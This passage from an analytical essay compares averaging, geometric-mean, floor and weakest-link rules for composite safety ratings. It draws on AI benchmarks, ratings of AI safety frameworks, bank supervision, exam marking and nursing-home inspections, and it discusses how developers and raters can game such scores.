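Weights matter less under a strict rule. *FDE-Bench* (2026) tests how well AI agents configure software environments, using a cascade of four pass-or-fail layers. The software must build and then start before the tests of its behaviour and its conformance to requirements count. Changing the layer weights from 20%, 25%, 35% and 20% to 25% each altered some partial scores, but it could not alter any verdict on whether an agent had solved a task, because solving a task means passing all four layers. The overall order of the seven models also stayed the same.

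An earlier pilot of *FDE-Bench* scored two of the layers by the fraction of checks passed, which made scores depend on how many checks a task had. One failure in four checks gave 75%, and one in twenty gave 95%. The pass-or-fail layers give every task the same set of possible scores, but a layer with more checks is still harder to pass. If an agent passes each check 98% of the time, independently, it passes a layer of four checks 92% of the time and a layer of twenty only 67%.

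### Where companies spend their effort

A company that wants to raise an equally weighted average spends its money on the component where a point costs least. If the score is instead the minimum of the components, the company spends on the lowest-scoring one, whatever a point costs there.

Suppose a developer has $40,000 to spend before a rating. Component A scores 60, and raising it costs $4,000 a point. B scores 70 and costs $2,000 a point to raise, and C scores 80 and costs $1,000 a point to raise. No component can score above 100. The table shows the best use of the money under each rule.

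| Rule | A | B | C | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before spending | 60 | 70 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Arithmetic mean | 60 | 80 | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 60 | 80 | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Arithmetic mean, with a floor of 65 | 65 | 70 | 100 | 78.3 | 65 |
| Minimum | 70 | 70 | 80 | 73.3 | 70 |

With an average, the developer spends its money raising B and C by a total of 30 points and leaves A unchanged, while with a minimum it raises A by 10 points. Which is better depends on the harm that each component represents. If a point prevents the same amount of harm on any component, the average leads to three times as much protection for the same money. If the system fails whenever A fails, the 30 points on B and C are mostly wasted.

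The geometric mean penalises uneven scores, but here it leads to the same spending as the arithmetic mean. The amount a dollar spent on a component raises the geometric mean is inversely proportional to the component's score times its cost per point. This product, in thousands of dollars, is 240 for A, 140 for B and 80 for C, so a dollar still raises the mean most when spent on C and least when spent on A. A designer who adopts a geometric mean to force work on weak components should check how much that work costs.

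The minimum doesn't reward improvements to components other than the lowest. In the example, the developer could let C slip from 80 to 70 without lowering its composite score. Raising the minimum also becomes more expensive as the components draw level. Once A reaches 70, the next point costs $6,000, because A and B must both rise. From 80 onwards, each point costs $7,000. If nobody knows how to improve the worst component, the rule gives the developer no reason to improve anything.

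Softening a weakest-link rule reduces the pressure to improve the worst component. Chaffee and colleagues conceded this when the Federal Reserve began to tolerate a single Deficient-1 grade. The Board replied in the Federal Register (2025) that a firm still has a reason to act, because it would lose its "well managed" status if that grade fell to Deficient-2.

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) studies a more general version of this problem, in which a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a strong reward for the measured ones draws effort away from the rest. In one of the paper's examples, teachers whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may neglect to teach creative thinking. The employer can sometimes do better by paying a fixed wage. The carmakers that strengthened only the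 side of the car that insurers tested fit the same pattern.

A minimum gives an especially strong reward for improving the worst component. With five equally weighted components, a one-point gain there raises the overall score five times as much as it would under an average. By Holmström and Milgrom's reasoning, this stronger reward will also pull more effort away from unrated dangers. When the components have nearly equal scores, measurement error may determine which one gets the funding, and the funding may move to another component after the next round of tests.

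Each component is often the responsibility of a different team. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) imagines a low-lying island where each citizen builds the dike along one stretch of the coast. The sea comes in at the lowest dike, so everyone's protection equals the minimum. He argues that people neglect such goods less than goods to which contributions add up, because a neighbour's high dike can't make up for a low one.

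The same holds for teams. Suppose three teams have each brought their component to 80, and one lets its own slip to 60. The average falls by 6.7 points but the minimum falls by 20, so a team whose reward depends on the score has far more to lose under the minimum. However, the minimum makes it harder to get started. If all three components are at 60, a team that reaches 80 alone raises the average by 6.7 points but leaves the minimum at 60. Each team has a reason to wait until it is sure the others will improve theirs too, so somebody has to coordinate them.

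### Gaming the components

A developer can also raise a system's score without making the system safer in the way the score's designer intended. The table applies several methods of doing this to a system whose four components start with equal weights and scores of 90, 90, 90 and 30.

| What changes | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75 | 30 |
| The developer raises each 90 to 97 | 80.3 | 30 |
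| The designer adds two easy components, each at 100 | 83.3 | 30 |
| The designer merges the 30 with one 90, keeping their combined weight | 75 | 60 |
| The designer drops the 30 | 90 | 90 |
| The rater changes the 30 to 60 | 82.5 | 60 |

With a cutoff of 80, the developer can get the system to pass on the mean by collecting a few easy points on other components or persuading the designer to add easy tests. Neither method improves the component that scored 30, so the minimum stays the same.

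Floors limit how far a developer can go in this way. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026) rates AI models used in finance on seven dimensions, each from 0 to 5. For high-stakes work it recommends an average of at least 4 and no dimension below 3, so that a strong total cannot hide one critical failure. With equal weights, six 5s and a 0 would average 4.3 and pass without the floor. A developer can still leave a model's worst dimension at 3 and raise the average through the other dimensions.

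The minimum is vulnerable to changes in the list of components. Merging a component that scores 30 with one that scores 90, at equal weight, raises the minimum from 30 to 60, although neither component has improved. If the weaker component gets only a fifth of the weight, the minimum rises to 78. Euro NCAP's treatment of pedestrian protection is an example of such a merger, though not evidence that anyone intended to game the rating. Dropping the weaker component altogether raises the minimum by 60 points and the mean by 15. OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework had the same kind of effect, whatever the motive.

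If a formula ignores missing evidence, as the one in Maiorano's software does, the effect is the same as dropping a component. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) proposes a stricter treatment for AI agents. It combines four dimensions of readiness with a geometric mean, then applies rules that can block release however high the mean is. An agent without evidence on compliance or governance fails, so its developer gains nothing by withholding unfavourable results on either.

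A developer can exploit noise by retesting. The gate described earlier catches a component two standard deviations below the sound level 64% of the time, so the component gets through a single test 36% of the time. If the developer can test three times and submit only the best result, the component gets through 74% of the time, assuming that errors are independent between tests and that the other components pass. The designer can prevent this by counting every attempt or by averaging them.

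In the last row of the table, the rater changes the 30 to 60, which raises the mean by 7.5 points and the minimum by 30. To raise a mean from 75 to 80, a company needs 20 more points from its raters, on one component or spread across the four, but to raise the minimum it only has to persuade whoever rates the worst component. If that rater knows that a bad grade will block the product, giving a slightly better one may also seem kinder.

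### Do raters avoid a fatal grade?

The clearest evidence comes from schools. For years, New York high-school teachers marked the Regents Examinations, which are exit exams, for students at their own schools. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2016) estimates that teachers inflated about 40% of the scores near the pass marks. Andrews (2016) reports that students were five times as likely to score 65, the pass mark, as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history.

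In the journal version, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) estimate that an inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points. Later reforms eliminated the manipulation, so the teachers' leniency depended on how the state organised the marking.

The exams resemble a weakest-link rule, since failing one can stop a student from graduating. But the study shows how raters behave near a cutoff, and an average with a cutoff also tempts them to be lenient, so the study does not show that a weakest-link rule produces more leniency than an average would.

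Inspecting nursing homes is closer to supervising companies. US state inspectors record the deficiencies they find in each home and grade their severity. In *Understatement of Nursing Homes' Serious Care Problems*, a 2009 report by the US Government Accountability Office, directors of the inspection agencies in seven states said that pressure from the industry or from legislators may have compromised inspections.

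GAO also asked inspectors about their agencies' citation practices. About 20% nationwide, and more than 40% in five states, said their agency did not cite certain deficiencies, did not cite any above a certain level of scope and severity, or let homes correct a problem without a citation. Only four state directors acknowledged such practices. One inspector recalled a supervisor objecting that too many citations would confuse the home and create a hostile environment.

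Only one of the three practices involves avoiding the worst grades, and the 20% figure covers all three. GAO describes the problems as isolated cases in a minority of states. It also found more ordinary reasons for lenient grading, such as heavy workloads and poor training. About a quarter of inspectors said their initial training had not prepared them to cite deficiencies at the right level.

In separate testimony, GAO noted that federal regulators had introduced immediate sanctions for homes that repeatedly harmed residents. Inspectors therefore knew that some findings could have automatic consequences. GAO did not show that the sanctions made inspectors more lenient. In the states it reviewed, missed serious deficiencies had become less common since 2004.

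Federal Reserve supervisors, however, did not avoid deficient grades altogether, since almost half of the large firms were rated not well managed under the old rule. Supervisors may still have given fewer deficient grades than they would have without the consequences, but the published totals don't show whether they did. The Board sometimes softened the consequences instead of changing the grade. It says in the Federal Register that it had sometimes taken no enforcement action after a Deficient-1 grade, although its rules presumed that it would.

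There is little direct evidence on weakest-link rules, because none of these sources compares raters who know that one bad grade means failure with similar raters whose grades are averaged. Still, the exam results make the suspicion reasonable when the rater is close to the party being rated and the result is near the cutoff.

### When nearly everyone fails something

A strict rule can also stop a score from distinguishing between good and bad performers. The Federal Reserve's old rule still divided large firms almost in half, but not by financial strength. In the second quarter of 2025, the firms classed as not well managed had an average capital ratio about three percentage points higher than the others. If most of the deficient grades were in governance, one could learn a good deal about a firm's governance from its status, but almost nothing about its capital.

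The problem is much worse in ratings of AI companies' safety frameworks, which explain how the companies will manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria, for 780 scores in total. They drew the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each score runs from 0%, for a framework that does not mention the subject, to 100%.

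The criteria belong to four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. The overall score is a weighted average, and the median company got 18%. The next table also shows each company's lowest dimension score.

| Company | Average | Lowest dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% (analysis) |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% (analysis) |
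| G42 | 24% | 17% (identification) |
| Meta | 21% | 15% (governance) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% (governance) |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% (identification) |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% (identification) |
| xAI | 16% | 5% (treatment) |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% (analysis) |
| Magic | 11% | 8% (treatment) |
| Naver | 10% | 7% (identification and analysis) |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% (analysis) |

Even with only four components, the minimum separates most of the companies. Ranking by the minimum moves OpenAI above Anthropic, whose average depends heavily on a governance score of 49%. Microsoft falls from joint sixth to joint ninth, and xAI from joint eighth to joint last. The appendix gives slightly different figures for some companies, including 25% instead of 28% for OpenAI's analysis of risks, but OpenAI would stay ahead of Anthropic.

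Applying the minimum to the 65 criteria gives all twelve companies 0%. None of them expresses the risk it will accept entirely in numbers, as a probability multiplied by a severity, and none justifies departures from the levels of risk that other industries accept. Without these two criteria, every company would still get 0%, because eleven score 0% for having outsiders search for unknown risks and the other, Amazon, scores 0% for explaining why it excludes certain risks.

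The zeros are useful to a regulator who needs a framework to meet every criterion, because they show that none does. But they don't help an investor compare the companies, and they don't reward a company for improving. A company's minimum would still be 0% if it copied the best provision any of the twelve has made on each criterion, although Stelling and colleagues calculate that its average would be 51%, almost three times the median.

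A designer could break the ties by comparing the companies' worst scores, then their second-worst, and so on until they differ. When every company has several zeros, this ranks them by how few zeros they have. A company could then move up by barely mentioning a subject it had ignored, since Stelling and colleagues give 10% for a minimal reference. Raising a score from 25% to 90% would help only if the company was tied with a rival on all the lower scores.
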